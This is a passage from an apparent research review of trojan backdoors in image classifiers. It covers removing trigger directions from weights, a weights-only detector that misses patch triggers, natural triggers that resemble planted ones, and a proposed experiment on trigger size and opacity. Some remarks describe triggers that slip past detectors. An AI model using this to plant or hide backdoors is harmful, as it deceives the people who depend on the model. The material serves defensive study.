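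Karayalçin and colleagues gave each model the same $N$ images with and without the trigger and calculated the average difference in its activations at each layer $l$:

$$r^l = \frac{1}{N}\sum\left(x_t^l - x^l\right)$$

Here $x^l$ is the layer's activations for a clean image, and $x_t^l$ is its activations for the triggered version. If the direction $r^l$ encodes the trojan, adding it to a clean image's activations should make the model predict the target class, and subtracting it from a triggered image's activations should restore the correct label.

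Adding the direction and subtracting it both worked to some extent across 33 models with an attack success rate of at least 90%. Adding it to all tokens made the models classify 94% of clean images as the target class. Subtracting it raised the share of triggered images classified correctly from 2% to 54%.

Removing the direction from the weights had a stronger effect. For each weight matrix $W$ that writes to the tokens, the new matrix is

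$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \hat r\hat r^{\mathsf T}W$$

where $\hat r$ is the chosen direction, scaled to length 1. The layer can then no longer write anything along that direction. This lowered the average ASR from 98% to 7%, while clean accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, from 82.8% to 82.0%. The only exception was the blended cartoon on CIFAR-100. For every other attack, the ASR dropped below 5%.

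Triggers differed in where the model processed them. With the white patch, adding the direction to all tokens activated the trojan from the earliest layers, but information about the trigger reached the summary token late. It arrived sooner for warps, for BPP (an attack that reduces the number of colours), and for hidden text, where it arrived around the fifth or sixth layer. Two other transformer designs showed a similar contrast between the white patch and the warp.

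Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that subtle triggers make a small change that the model can detect in each tile separately. A fixed pattern puts different content in different tiles, so the model has to detect the parts in their positions and then combine them.

Whether a trigger puts the same pattern in the same place each time seems to matter more than how much of the image it covers. The paper contrasts static patches with stealthy, distributed triggers, but size does not separate the two groups. The blended cartoon covers the whole image and behaved like a static patch. The input-aware trigger is a patch, but it changes from image to image, and adding one fixed direction in the early layers did not fully activate it. The same was true of the warp and BPP triggers.

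The trigger's amplitude may matter too. Karayalçin and colleagues made adversarial examples by changing each pixel value by at most 8/255, or about 3% of the full range. When such a change sent a clean image to the target class of a warp or BPP trojan, it often shifted the middle layers' activations in the trojan's direction. This didn't happen with the white patch. A search limited to faint changes can probably imitate a faint trigger by accident, but not a bright one.

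The same study includes a detector that reads only the weights. For each class, it counts how many of the early layers' weights align strongly with the weights that the final layer uses to recognise that class. It then compares the two highest counts:

$$Z=\frac{s_{\text{top}}-s_{\text{second}}}{\max(\text{standard deviation of the other scores},\,t)}$$

The threshold $t$ also sets the minimum strength for an alignment to count. A $Z$ above 3 marks the top class as a likely target. The detector needs no images and takes about a minute per model. It easily found warps and BPP, gave borderline results for hidden text, and failed on patch triggers.

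This is the opposite of what visibility would suggest, since people found the warp the hardest trigger to notice in Nguyen and Tran's test. The result comes from only one detector, though, and an attacker who controls the training could probably evade it. The layer analysis also required full knowledge of the trigger, so a defender could not repeat it on a suspicious model. And because the attacks differ in area, amplitude and variation, the study can't show how much each property contributes.

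### Triggers that nobody planted

Every benchmark in the table relies on planted trojans, and real faults may be different. Casper and colleagues warn that networks learn trojans unusually strongly, citing Khaddaj and colleagues. But Khaddaj and colleagues assume that trojans are strong, because they think a detector has to assume something.

Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet and kept the correct labels. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" for pictures of other things with hats. The trigger is visible and recognisable, but someone checking the data would find only correctly labelled cats in hats.

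An attacker may not need to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball", whatever else is in the picture. Earlier researchers found that deer antlers have a similar effect in CIFAR-10. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that nobody can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. A defence that assumes a small trigger of a particular shape will fail if the attacker uses a visible object, such as a hat, that doesn't fit that assumption.

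Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let $g(k)$ be the model's average output on new examples with a feature after training on exactly $k$ examples that have it. The output is a number that is higher when the model favours the given label more clearly. The feature's strength is the effect of one more example:

$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$$

If the average output is 2.0 after training on 100 images with a red square and 2.1 after training on 101, the square's strength at 100 images is 0.1. A common, weak feature such as grass would add much less. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data to estimate these values for a red square on 1% of CIFAR-10 images.

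An attacker could plant a weaker trigger, but then some other feature would control the model more effectively. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a defence would then have no basis for singling out the planted trigger. Their argument is persuasive if the user wants to know what could make the model fail, but less so if they want to know whether a supplier tampered with it, because a strong natural feature is not evidence either way. The method also needs the training data, which a user with only the finished model doesn't have.

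Both kinds of benchmark can count a correct finding as an error when it involves a natural feature. If a detector finds a natural trigger in a clean model, the result counts as a false alarm, even though the weakness is real. If a person names a natural association that appears in a tool's picture, the answer counts as wrong in the survey. Making the planted trigger recognisable doesn't solve this, because people can recognise many natural features too.

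Reese and colleagues looked for signs of this in TrojAI. Using each team's best detector, they listed the clean models that at least half of the teams had misjudged. In most rounds, these made up between 4% and 14% of the clean models. In one language round, half of the 36 misjudged models came from just one of the 11 possible datasets, a set of grocery reviews.

A misjudged model does not necessarily have a natural trigger, because the detectors might have had trouble with an unfamiliar dataset. In several rounds, the misjudged models also tended to have had more adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small changes to its inputs.

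In a more direct test, the researchers optimised patches to fool both clean and trojaned traffic-sign classifiers from the September 2022 round. They tried three patch sizes on the sign and three in a corner of the background. Large patches often fooled both types of model. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of its area, similar to the real polygon triggers.

Some of these small patches worked more than 80% of the time, all on trojaned models, and many were rediscoveries of the trojan. Among the successful patches on classes with a planted trigger, 73% produced the same wrong label as that trigger, and several also looked like it. Without the patches that overlapped with planted triggers, clean and trojaned models were about equally easy to fool. None of the remaining small patches on signs was nearly as reliable as the planted triggers, which worked almost every time.

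Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities did not appear to interfere with TrojAI's scores. In their executive summary, they sound more worried and write that such vulnerabilities blur the line between a flawed model and an attacked one. Their choice of round may explain part of the difference. Most teams had misjudged only 1 of the 108 clean models in that round, compared with 36 of 252 in the language round, so it was one of the least likely to show interference. They also tested only patches, although a natural trigger can be any feature of the scene.

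One of their examples is a soccer field. A classifier of aerial photographs might learn that soccer fields indicate schools, in which case a military base could disguise itself by building one. To look for such weaknesses systematically, they compared a model's error rates on photographs of the same class with and without some property:

$$S=\frac{p-p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}}$$

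Here $p$ and $p'$ are the error rates in the two groups, $n$ and $n'$ are the group sizes, and $p^*$ is the error rate of the two groups combined. With error rates of 30% and 15% in groups of 200, the score is about 3.6. A difference this large would rarely occur by chance in a single comparison.

In a model trained on over a million satellite images, the score for military facilities was −14.3 when photographs taken between 8:00 and 9:00 were compared with the rest. This was the most extreme score from many time windows, but that selection alone would hardly produce such a large value. The hour itself may still not be the cause, because the analysis assumes that properties such as time and location are independent, while many satellites pass over a given region at about the same time each day.

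A property like the time of day doesn't fit the usual categories of trigger. It can change the light and shadows across the whole image, and a person might well notice these without thinking of them as a trigger.

### Changing only the size or the opacity

A controlled experiment could show whether size and visibility affect software and people differently. Researchers could use 20 recognisable pictures as triggers, each in six settings, and train a separate classifier for each combination of picture and setting. In three settings, they would paste the picture onto images of 224 by 224 pixels as an opaque square 32, 64 or 128 pixels wide, which covers 2%, 8% or 33% of the image. In the other three, they would blend it over the whole image at 10%, 20% or 40% opacity.

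All versions should come from the same 32-pixel original, because otherwise the larger ones would also contain more detail. Including 20 clean models for comparison, the total is 140 models.

All the trojaned models should have a similar attack success rate (ASR), say between 94% and 96%. Otherwise, a trigger might be harder to find only because the model responds to it less often. Small or faint triggers may need more poisoned images to reach that range, so equalising the ASR would make the poisoning rate vary. The researchers could check whether this affects the results by training another 120 trojaned models with equal poisoning rates and letting the ASR vary. If trigger size had the same effect in both sets, neither the ASR nor the poisoning rate would be likely to explain it.

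TrojAI's simpler image models took 5 to 10 hours each to train on an A100 graphics processor. At that rate, all 260 models would take 1,300 to 2,600 hours, which a well-funded laboratory could afford.

Each model would then go through three tests:

- Two detectors, one that penalises large masks and one that reads only the weights, would score the model.
- People would look at a tool's pictures from trojaned and clean models and name any trigger they recognised, without a list of options. The tool would have to be able to fill the whole picture as well as draw a patch.
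- Other people would look at clean and triggered photographs and say which ones someone had altered.

With 100 people per setting, the standard error for a single trojan would be at most 5 percentage points, as in the survey by Casper and colleagues. Two settings would then have to differ by about 14 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Using many different pictures is at least as important as having many participants, because similar tools in that survey could differ widely on the same trigger.

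Some studies have already done parts of this experiment. The tests of Neural Cleanse, BackdoorBench and Lin and colleagues' saliency maps all varied the size of a square trigger, but used only software to judge the results. Casper and colleagues used both people and CLIP as judges, but all their patches were the same size, and they used CLIP to recognise the trigger in a picture, not to decide whether a model contained a trojan.

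Comparing the opacity settings would test the role of visibility most directly. More viewers should notice the blended picture in the photographs at 40% opacity than at 10%. If people looking at the tool's output name the picture equally often at both levels, a benchmark could use imperceptible triggers and still have human judges. If they name it less often at 10% although the ASR is the same, tools are probably worse at showing what a network has learned from a faint trigger, which would be a practical reason to keep using visible triggers in tests with people.
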